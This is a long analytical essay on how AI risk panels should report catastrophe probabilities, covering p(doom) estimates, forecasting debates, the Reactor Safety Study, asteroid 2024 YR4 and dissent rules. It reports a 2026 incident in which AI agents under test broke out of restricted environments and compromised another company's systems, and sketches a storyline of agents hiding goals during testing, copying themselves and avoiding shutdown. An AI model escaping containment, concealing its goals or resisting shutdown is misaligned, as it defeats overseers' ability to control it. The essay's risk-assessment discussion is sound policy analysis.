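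The Panel's two groups can also overlap, like those in the interim Safety Report's sentence on the pace of progress. An expert who gives extinction a 10% chance could call it both plausible and, on the British yardstick, "highly unlikely". "Dismiss" suggests a much lower probability, but the passage doesn't give one.

Other experts had already called the incident less remarkable than it sounded. In July, before METR's investigation, John Thickstun of Cornell University called it "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, arguing that warnings of danger also advertise a company's power. In *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), researchers describe the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Carelessness could explain the missed warnings from May. It is a weaker explanation for the previously unknown flaw that the agents found in July,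 because ordinary diligence does not protect against a flaw that nobody has discovered.

On the other side, Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says two escalations were missing: treating humans as obstacles to overcome and seeking to take over completely. A sceptic could accept this description but reply that the missing steps are the ones that would make it a catastrophe.

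Some writers accept that the danger is real but object to the language used to describe it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of predictions of environmental apocalypse, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without volition. It calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe, which is the purpose of a storyline.

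According to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These conflicts make it more important for the Panel to explain how it reached judgements that outsiders cannot check, though they don't show that any finding is wrong.

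News coverage left out most of the Panel's caution about the future. The press release warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which Global Issues reprinted from the UN's own news service, turned this into a warning about "current firewalls". If a panel wants people to notice both halves of a sentence such as "we do not predict this, and we are not reassured", it should probably put that sentence in the headline.

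### The reasonable worst case and the RAND assessment

Emergency planners often choose a scenario to prepare for instead of predicting what will happen. The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, describes each risk through a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely variants. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition involved up to 840,000 deaths. The register places each scenario on a grid of impact and likelihood, with five likelihood bands from under 0.2% to over 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood covers a five-year period.

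A hospital can use a worst-case scenario to decide how many beds it might need. The weakness of a single scenario is that everyone plans for the same event. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry reported in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios instead of a single worst case.

The 2023 register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, and gave it no scenario or place on the grid. Loss of control would be hard to place on it. At a constant rate of risk, Christiano's 15% over three years would be about 24% over five, in the second-highest band. The superforecasters' median of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.14% over an average five-year period, in the lowest band. The two figures describe different outcomes, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Officials also cannot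 set aside the highly unlikely variants when experts disagree about which variants those are.

The register's method would work better for narrower AI risks. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a Harvard paper on terrorism that uses AI, which sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The researchers then work backwards from such an attack to its likely causes, including poorly safeguarded models and models that anyone can download. The result is close to a storyline, with a scale of harm that emergency services can plan around.

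In the United States, a 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and a RAND team carried out the work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and AI. The evidence is uneven across these risks. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large eruptions and impacts occur from the traces of past ones, but no such record exists for AI. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox cite Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions cannot be tested by experiment.

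RAND treated AI mainly as something that could worsen other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. It also included the possibility that humans would become disempowered, but gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. This lets RAND list AI alongside better-understood dangers without inventing a figure, but a budget official can't tell from the list whether AI deserves more money than volcanoes.

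### A loss-of-control finding in the IPCC's form

An AI panel could combine parts of these methods. The following wording is invented, and it uses the IPCC's terms:

"In 2026, AI agents under test broke out of restricted environments and compromised another company's systems before people stopped them (high confidence). The panel cannot rule out an irreversible loss of human control by 2035 if developers continue to train more capable agents by current methods (limited evidence, low agreement). The panel gives no likelihood because its members disagree about whether it is low. In one storyline, agents hide unwanted goals during testing, gain access to many organisations' systems during ordinary use, and copy themselves faster than people can remove them."

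This finding alerts planners to the outcome even though the evidence is limited, and it separates what has happened from what might happen. The condition about current methods matters because Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds also depends on how developers behave. Governments could intervene at several points in the storyline, for example by limiting how many systems one agent can reach or by requiring companies to keep a way to shut down every copy.

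The weakest phrase in the AI finding is "cannot rule out", which is true of both a one-in-a-million event and a coin flip. The IPCC has the same problem when it reports on ice sheets, but it also gives a sea level rise of nearly 2 metres, so an engineer can at least work out the cost of a higher wall. The AI finding gives no comparable measure of severity. A worst case in the style of the UK's National Risk Register would help, for example "agents disable hospital networks in three countries for two weeks". That is much less severe than a permanent loss of control, but a health ministry could estimate its cost and decide how many hospitals need to be able to run without their networks.

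## Whether a panel should publish a probability of catastrophe

A panel could replace "cannot rule out" with a probability. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has published one for an AI catastrophe, but many individuals have given their own estimate, known in the field as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites similar figures: 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly".

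Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk but that 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A panel has to decide whether not knowing how to estimate the risk is a reason to leave out a number.

### The case for a number

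Readers disagree about what "unlikely" means, and printing a number beside the word reduces the disagreement. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people who refuse to give a number but call the risk "negligible" are still making a forecast, and readers can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a million. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site with an interest in people giving numbers, but her point holds regardless.

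Numbers also let readers check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happens, the person's estimate of a catastrophe rises to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent because they imply a one in 100,000 chance (1% × 0.1%) of the attack followed by the catastrophe, which is ten times the chance the person gave to a catastrophe by any route. Hickman calls the change a tenfold update, which would have been consistent, so she probably wrote the wrong figure. Readers could not have found this error if she had written only that the person became "more worried".

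Repeated estimates can show how opinion responds to events. Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Hickman chose a question on which the site did well, so this example is weak evidence of forecasters' accuracy in general. Readers of AI assessments have no such series of estimates, so they can't tell whether the Hugging Face breach changed the UN Panel members' estimates of a catastrophe, or by how much.

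Governments also have to compare the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent, and they can't calculate the expected harm if a panel says only that it "cannot rule out" a disaster. Bengio said in February 2026 that policymakers need to take a possible catastrophe seriously even without proof, as with climate tipping points, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). This is sound advice, but a finance ministry would still have to decide how much to spend on precautions.

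If a panel gives no figure, officials will find one elsewhere, and figures change as people repeat them. Hubinger's estimate of 10% was for the next ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to the 2030 football World Cup. At a constant rate of risk, 10% over ten years is about 4% by then. L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* credits Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. Even a speaker who avoids numbers may seem to imply one. Bengio has compared the current path of AI development to playing Russian roulette with humanity, which, taken literally, means a risk of one in six, though he probably didn't intend that figure.

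Publishing a careful number doesn't prevent headlines from hiding disagreement. AI Impacts released the full distribution of answers to its 2023 survey, in which the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. Semafor reported the survey under the headline *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, although few of those researchers would have agreed on 5%. Readers who doubted the headline could at least look up the survey, but there is nothing comparable to consult for Hubinger's 10%.

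### The case against a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against using such figures in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. No one has a reliable model either, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments behave. Estimates therefore rely on judgement, and people's judgements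 differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk was 12%, while the lower quartile of superforecasters' estimates was close to zero.

Hickman answers that nuclear escalation has no good set of past cases either, and analysts still learn from asking how a particular event would change the odds. That is a good reason for analysts to make estimates, but a weaker reason to send them to a minister, who sees the result without the reasoning. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast host accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-off event. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object to governments relying on these particular estimates.

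Part of their objection is about legitimacy. If a government bans the open release of powerful AI models, it should be able to explain the ban to the companies and researchers who lose out. Many of them would not be satisfied to hear that 40 experts felt the risk was about 5%.

People can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%. The example supports their point that officials don't handle such figures well, and also Hickman's, since nobody would have noticed the gap if Khan had only said she was optimistic.

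Their doubts about forecasting records are harder to assess. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1% and so overstates every rarer risk. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster's average Brier score to reliably beat the second's. But this assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that the judge averages over all of them. A judge could instead look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. If their true chances were one in a million, about 300 such events would be enough to reveal the overstatement, because if the risks really were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened (0.99³⁰⁰). But nobody has 300 rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the lack of past cases still prevents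 such a test for AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates run too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study the risk or take up forecasting. This is plausible for safety researchers. It fits the superforecasters less well, because they gave the lowest estimates even though Narayanan and Kapoor include them among the people with this bias.

A reader commenting below the essay raises a different problem. When astronomers estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth, they leave out any attempt to deflect it, so a government knows what the figure assumes. There is no obvious way to do the same for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. A commenter on Hanania's article about expert estimates adds that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will regulate AI. If a government took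 such a forecast as a reason not to regulate, that assumption would no longer hold.

A panel that agreed on one figure would face two more difficulties. The first is how to reach it. At a UN briefing in July 2026, Maria Ressa described the UN Panel's Preliminary Report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum that all 40 members accept. She also said that the members build towards the centre. Applied to a probability, the first approach would take the lowest estimate and the second would take the middle one. If five members hold estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the first gives 0.1% and the second gives 5%. Any figure between those two would depend on how well each member negotiates.

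The other difficulty is political. Bengio said at the same briefing that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. A probability can act like a recommendation. IDM notes that many risk frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and normally require action. If a panel's estimate rose from 9% to 11%, companies facing new rules would have a strong motive to attack the members who raised it. But leaving out the number gives only partial protection. Ahmed published his report on the Panel's links to AI funders four days after its first brief, which contained no probability of catastrophe.

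Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay on AI as Normal Technology in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They also say that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They object specifically to existential risk probabilities, so they and Hickman disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest.

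### When the spread matters to a decision

As with the sea wall, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability p of that loss is high enough:

p > C / L.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion. A rule that companies must be able to shut down every copy of an agent costs $100 million, so its threshold is $100 million divided by $1 trillion, or 0.01%. A long delay in training the most capable models costs $50 billion, so its threshold is 5%. These figures are invented. The table uses the same five estimates as before.

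| Estimate | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit of the shutdown rule | Net benefit of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | +$0.9 billion | −$49 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | +$9.9 billion | −$40 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | +$49.9 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $100 billion | +$99.9 billion | +$50 billion |
| 50% | $500 billion | +$499.9 billion | +$450 billion |

All five experts should support the shutdown rule, although their estimates differ by a factor of 500. The government therefore doesn't need to know who is right about the probability, and the panel need only report that no estimate is below 0.01%. For the delay, two experts' estimates are high enough to justify it, two are too low, and one is exactly at the threshold.

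The delay is worth its cost at the mean of the five estimates, 13.2%, but only because one expert said 50%. A panel that published only "13%" would hide that a $50 billion decision depends on one person's judgement. The possible mistakes also differ in size. If the lowest estimate is right, a government that imposes the delay loses $49 billion. If the highest is right, a government that doesn't impose it forgoes $450 billion.

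Thresholds rise when a precaution might fail. If each measure would prevent the disaster only one time in ten, the thresholds become 0.1% for the shutdown rule and 50% for the delay. The most sceptical expert would then be indifferent to the shutdown rule, and no expert's estimate would exceed the threshold for the delay. The effectiveness of a precaution matters as much as the probability of disaster, but most p(doom) surveys don't cover it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, no probability of disaster would justify the delay.

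If the loss is extinction and L includes all the people who would never be born, L becomes so large that almost any precaution passes the test at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In this case publishing p would add little, because the result depends on how much a government values future people.

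They advise governments to choose policies that work across a range of estimates and still help if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, agrees but says the policies should also hold up if the risk is high. The shutdown rule passes both tests. Nobody can apply either test to an expensive policy without knowing the range, and Hickman asks them what it is. A published probability therefore matters most for expensive policies, where opponents of publication have the strongest reason to distrust it.

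According to another comment on Hanania's article, a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. That is true for the shutdown rule but not for the delay, because 2% and 17% fall on opposite sides of the delay's threshold.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Officials have published probabilities of disasters with few or no precedents before. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released its Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With no record of large meltdowns to count, his team broke possible accidents into steps, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the results. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary said that 100 reactors together were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people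 or more, with a chance of roughly one in a million per year. That comparison left out later deaths from cancer.

The commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group said that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error ranges were "greatly understated". It pointed to thin data and to failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from a fire that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying the separate rates would give an equally precise-looking figure that understates the risk about tenfold.

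Lewis's group also criticised the summary as a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

The rest of the study held up better than its headline figure. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. The Three Mile Island accident began with a minor malfunction, when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Lewis's group had praised the general method and urged regulators to use it more, which they later did. Supporters of publication can point out that the commission would have learned less without the calculation, and opponents that the figure in the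 summary gave critics an easy target and drew attention away from the more useful findings. An AI panel would also have less to work from than Rasmussen, who knew how often components such as pumps fail.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA and the European Space Agency published the probability of impact and revised it as observations arrived. The probability passed 1% in late January 2025, peaked at 3.1% on 18 February by NASA's estimate, and fell to about 0.004% within a week.

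The probability rose because each observation shortened the strip of space through which the asteroid might pass, not because anyone had made a mistake. In a simplified calculation, Earth, almost 13,000 km wide, fills 1% of a strip 1.3 million km long and about 3% of a strip 400,000 km long. The probability keeps rising until an observation shows that Earth is outside the strip, and then it drops sharply. Of 100 asteroids that reach 3%, about 97 should miss Earth. Astronomers had explained this while the figure was still rising, so the fall did not discredit them.

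NASA's peak estimate of 3.1% and the European agency's 2.8% came from separate calculations, but they were close because both agencies modelled the same asteroid's orbit with the same physics. AI experts with similar qualifications can give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of hundreds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimates for rarer asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe, but they think the method can't transfer to AI. The asteroid estimates extrapolate to large impacts from thousands of small ones that scientists have observed.

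An AI panel could still copy the way asteroid specialists handle warnings. They had agreed in advance that a 1% chance of impact would trigger an international notice. The threshold was public before anyone knew which asteroid would cross it, so nobody could accuse them of choosing it to suit the case.

### Between silence and a single figure

A panel has several other options, and some help more than others with the two decisions in the example. The wordings in the table are invented, except for the forecast in the last row.

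| Option | What the panel prints | Shutdown rule (0.01%) | Delay (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed figure | "The probability is about 5%." | Worth taking | At the threshold, with the disagreement hidden |
| Orders of magnitude | "No member is below 1 in 1,000. Most are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10." | Worth taking | No answer, since 5% lies inside the range |
| The spread | "Members' estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%." | Worth taking | Depends on whom the government believes |
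| Precursors | "The chance that AI agents cause $1 billion in damage by 2030 is 30%." | Indirect help | Indirect help |
| An outside forecast | "An outside body gives a chance below 5% by 2050." | No answer, since the forecast is only an upper limit | Not worth taking on this forecast |

A panel that can't defend the difference between 3% and 5% can reasonably report only an order of magnitude. Alex Bates takes a similar view in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He calculates a chance of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that a mean misleads when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, so he prefers to show the distribution. A government comparing costs with expected losses still needs the mean, so a panel that publishes broad ranges should also release the individual estimates.

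Panel members can publish the spread of their estimates without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree on the event and the date. The drawback is that readers may remember only one estimate, usually the highest or the middle one, as Semafor's headline shows. The Irish Times quotes Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But a government can still use a wide spread, because it shows that experts know little. Véliz doesn't dismiss all the estimates equally, since she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

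Precursors are smaller or earlier events that would make a catastrophe more likely or show that it was getting closer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers have long thought could together lead to a loss of control: a system whose goal conflicts with what people want, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that don't prevent it. He thinks all three were met in the summer of 2026. A panel could forecast how often they will be met together in the next two years and how much harm will result, and later events would show whether it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, as long as the outcome is unambiguous and means something outside a test. Their example of a bad one is a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at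 96%, but the question defined intelligence by exam results.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from its precursors requires an assumption about how small losses relate to large ones. For asteroids, that relationship can be derived from physics. For AI, a year of costly but contained breaches might mean that a catastrophe is near, or that people are getting better at containing breaches.

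A panel could split the catastrophe into steps instead, as Rasmussen did with reactor accidents. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to supply four probabilities: that a sufficiently powerful AI will exist (A), that somebody will tell it to do something catastrophic (B), that somebody will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences will protect us (D). If B and C are independent, the overall risk is

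A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D).

With invented values of 50%, 20%, 10% and 90%, the result is 1.4%. If D is 99%, the risk falls to 0.14%, and if D is 50%, it rises to 7%. Two experts could differ by a factor of 50 only because they disagree about defences, which researchers can study. Bengio also tells readers to assume no relevant change in regulation. This partly solves the baseline problem, because companies can keep improving their products in the scenario while the rules stay the same. The steps may share a cause, which is the weakness Lewis's group found in the reactor study. For example, an AI capable enough to be dangerous (A) may also be better at defeating defences (D).

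A panel could also commission an outside forecasting body, as the Safety Report in effect did for the pace of AI progress when it cited the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel would not have to negotiate a figure, and the forecasters could update theirs monthly. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, ranging from a loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives to the death of 10% of humanity. The systems put the chance of that last outcome at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford likes the inclusion of smaller harms because people will be able to observe them.

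The figure depends largely on the choice of forecaster, however. A panel that picked this series would get a much lower figure than one that surveyed safety researchers. AI forecasters may also be weak on conditional questions, such as whether a delay would reduce the risk and by how much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

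For most panels, the best choice is probably to publish the spread of members' estimates for a defined event and date, alongside forecasts of precursors. The spread is enough for easy decisions, though not for hard ones, and sceptical members don't have to sign a figure they don't believe. Planning would still require more information. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose strategists forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government told only that the risk is 5% would know little about what to prepare for.

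### What would change each side's mind

Researchers could test whether publishing probabilities helps officials make decisions. They could give some officials a brief with a spread of probabilities and others the same brief with only the arguments, then ask both groups to choose among precautions with known costs. If the numbers did not make the officials' choices more consistent with their own stated priorities, the case for publishing them would be much weaker.

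Hickman expects estimates to move as evidence comes in, and she thinks people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust. If panel members' estimates barely changed after an event like the Hugging Face breach, or if forecasters with good records on short-term AI questions remained as divided as everyone else about catastrophe, the numbers would mostly reflect temperament. The limited evidence so far is discouraging for her view, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds.

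Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion could change in theory, though they don't expect it to. By their own standards, they should change it if somebody produced a validated model of how a catastrophe would happen, or if good evidence narrowed the range of reasonable opinion. A narrower range alone would not be enough, because they warn that future forecasters may stay close to the medians already published. A fair test would use groups who haven't seen earlier results, and such groups will be hard to find after September's publicity.

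Some people oppose publishing a probability of catastrophe because they fear its political effects, but withholding it may not prevent them. If ministries' own documents show officials relying on a 10% figure because they read it in a newspaper, the number has influenced the decision even though the panel did not publish it.

A panel could gather some of this evidence without publishing anything yet. Each member of the UN Panel could write down an estimate every year, for the same event and date, and the answers could be sealed for five years. The members could then check whether their estimates had changed in response to events, and use that record to decide whether to publish.

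## Dissents, minority statements and named views

A panel that publishes its members' estimates has to decide whether to name who gave each one. It faces the same choice with any sentence that some members reject. Suppose 40 members consider the finding "Current safeguards would stop an AI agent that tried to avoid shutdown", and 31 accept it while nine do not. The table shows five ways to report this split, from least to most disclosure, with invented wordings.

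| Form | What the panel prints | What a reader learns about this finding |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Members may not agree with every finding." | Nothing |
| Unnamed members | "Some members disagree with this finding." | At least two people disagree |
| Anonymous estimates | All 40 members' estimates of the chance that safeguards would work, without names | How many disagree and how strongly |
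| Recorded vote | "For: 31. Against: nine", followed by the names | Who disagrees, and so what they work on and who employs them |
| Signed minority statement | "A and B disagree, because agents have got past similar safeguards in tests." | Why two named members disagree |

A signed statement explains why members disagree with a finding but can understate how many do. Nine members might vote against a finding when only two have time to write a statement. A panel that wants to report both the reasons and the number of dissenters has to invite statements and hold a vote.

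### The disclaimers in AI reports

In the interim Safety Report of May 2024, Bengio stated that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular contributor or of the governments that supported it. That sentence remained in the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and in an October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent".

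All of these versions give the Chair ultimate responsibility, and the UK government's procedures for the first report also gave him the final say on wording. Read literally, the older disclaimer meant that the text did not represent the Chair's views, even though he had approved it. Adding "necessarily" fixes this, but readers still can't tell from the disclaimer whether the contributors disagree about minor wording or about major questions such as loss of control.

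The advisory panel's role also became narrower. Under the 2024 procedures, its members advised the Chair on the content, and he and the secretariat tried to bring them to a consensus. In a November update, Bengio (2025) wrote that the members "provided technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition repeats the phrase. A member who rejects a finding now has less reason to object in print, because nobody has claimed that the panel endorsed it. Governments can also stay off the panel. The January 2025 edition lists a member from the United States, but Bengio and colleagues do not include the country in their 2026 list. The list doesn't show whether the United States is absent because of a disagreement about the science.

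Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (they probably meant "unanimous"), in addition to the "broad consensus" described earlier. This is a stronger claim than the Safety Report's disclaimer, which doesn't say that contributors agree, but the Panel gives no threshold for "broad". *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a threshold before the General Assembly had created the Panel. It recommended notes of dissenting opinions and a separate advisory council that would approve reports by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus. If the Panel's 40 members used that rule, 27 could approve a report that the other 13 rejected.

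The two arrangements probably lead to different texts. If a contributor to the Safety Report can't persuade Bengio, the sentence stays as he wants it. In a group that seeks consensus, a determined minority can hold out until the others soften the sentence. Readers of the Safety Report know they can question Bengio about a bold claim, but no single person is responsible for the UN Panel's wording.

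### Ciarán Seoighe's notes

The interim Safety Report's short annex of differing views contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the member for Ireland. The 2024 procedures allowed panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft to have their views noted in the annex or in a footnote.

Seoighe objected first to the tone, which he found "excessively negative". Bengio had written that the future of AI is not predetermined, but Seoighe thought the language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice. In his other note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy systems, and called the absence of this topic "a significant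 omission".

Neither note disputes a finding. But the contributors to the same edition wrote that they disagreed on major questions, so the notes show only a small part of their disagreement. Only the 32 members of the advisory panel could add notes, which excluded the writers and senior advisers, among them some of the people with the strongest opinions. Members may also have had reasons to stay quiet. If five members object to a finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of putting the objection in writing, the chance that the report prints no objection is 0.8⁵, about 33%.

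Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Seoighe described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so his notes may represent the views of several researchers whom the report doesn't name.

The contents pages of the two full editions list no section for differing views, although a footnote wouldn't appear there. The 2024 procedures covered only the interim edition and its January 2025 successor, but the UK government's notice about them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still mentioned the option of noting dissent when it was updated in July 2025. Members of the 2026 panel may therefore have had the option and not used it. The 2026 edition moved further from Seoighe's second request. Bengio and colleagues left human rights to other assessments, including the UN Panel's, which has a chapter on human rights, information and democracy.

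The Safety Report also contains a different kind of named view, a Chair's note by Bengio in the January 2025 edition. He added it because OpenAI announced strong test results for its o3 model after the writing period ended on 5 December 2024. Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. The rest of the edition has no similar first-person admission about a forecast. The note is useful because readers learn that the person responsible for the text had underestimated progress on at least one test.

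### Rules in other bodies

The IPCC's rules for governments, which are separate from its rules for scientists, require them to make every effort to reach consensus when they approve reports. If they fail, the differing views are explained and, on request, recorded. Scientific differences go in the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the record of the meeting.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea (2025), quotes rules requiring lead authors to record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" but are still scientifically or technically valid. The authors need not say which of them holds such a view, and they decide whether it is valid. An author who disagrees with that decision can still withdraw. In 2014 the economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team writing the summary of the IPCC's report on impacts because he thought the draft too alarmist. Newspapers reported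 his reasons, but the summary does not include them.

Medicine regulators in the European Union name the experts who dissent. The committee that evaluates medicines for the European Medicines Agency has to seek a scientific consensus. If it can't reach one, European law requires its opinion to include the majority's position and the divergent positions, with the grounds for each. The agency publishes these with its assessment of the medicine, so a doctor can check whether the dissenters doubted that the drug worked or thought its side effects too serious. Dissent doesn't delay the decision, because the majority's position still counts as the committee's opinion.

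The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also let committee members publish dissents inside a report. Their 1980 report on low doses of radiation included two opposing dissents. The evidence came mostly from people who had received high doses, so the committee needed a model to estimate the risk at low ones. Edward Radford, the committee's chair, favoured a linear model, in which a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. Harald Rossi favoured a quadratic model, in which a tenth of the dose carries a hundredth of the risk. Most of the committee chose a mixture of the two. Readers could see that Radford thought the official estimate too low, that Rossi thought it too high, and that both objected to the choice of model. In 1990 another committee returned to the question and used a linear model for most cancers, as Radford had wanted.

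This case is closer to loss of control of AI than a drug approval is, because the scientists had to extrapolate beyond their data. An AI panel could publish a dissent from each end of its range of opinion, as long as each dissenter explained which assumption they rejected.

Central banks publish disagreement more regularly. The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted. In August 2025, four members wanted to keep the rate at 4.25%, four wanted 4% and one wanted 3.75%, so they voted again and chose 4% by 5–4. Announcing only the cut would have been accurate, but it would have hidden how close the committee came to leaving the rate unchanged.

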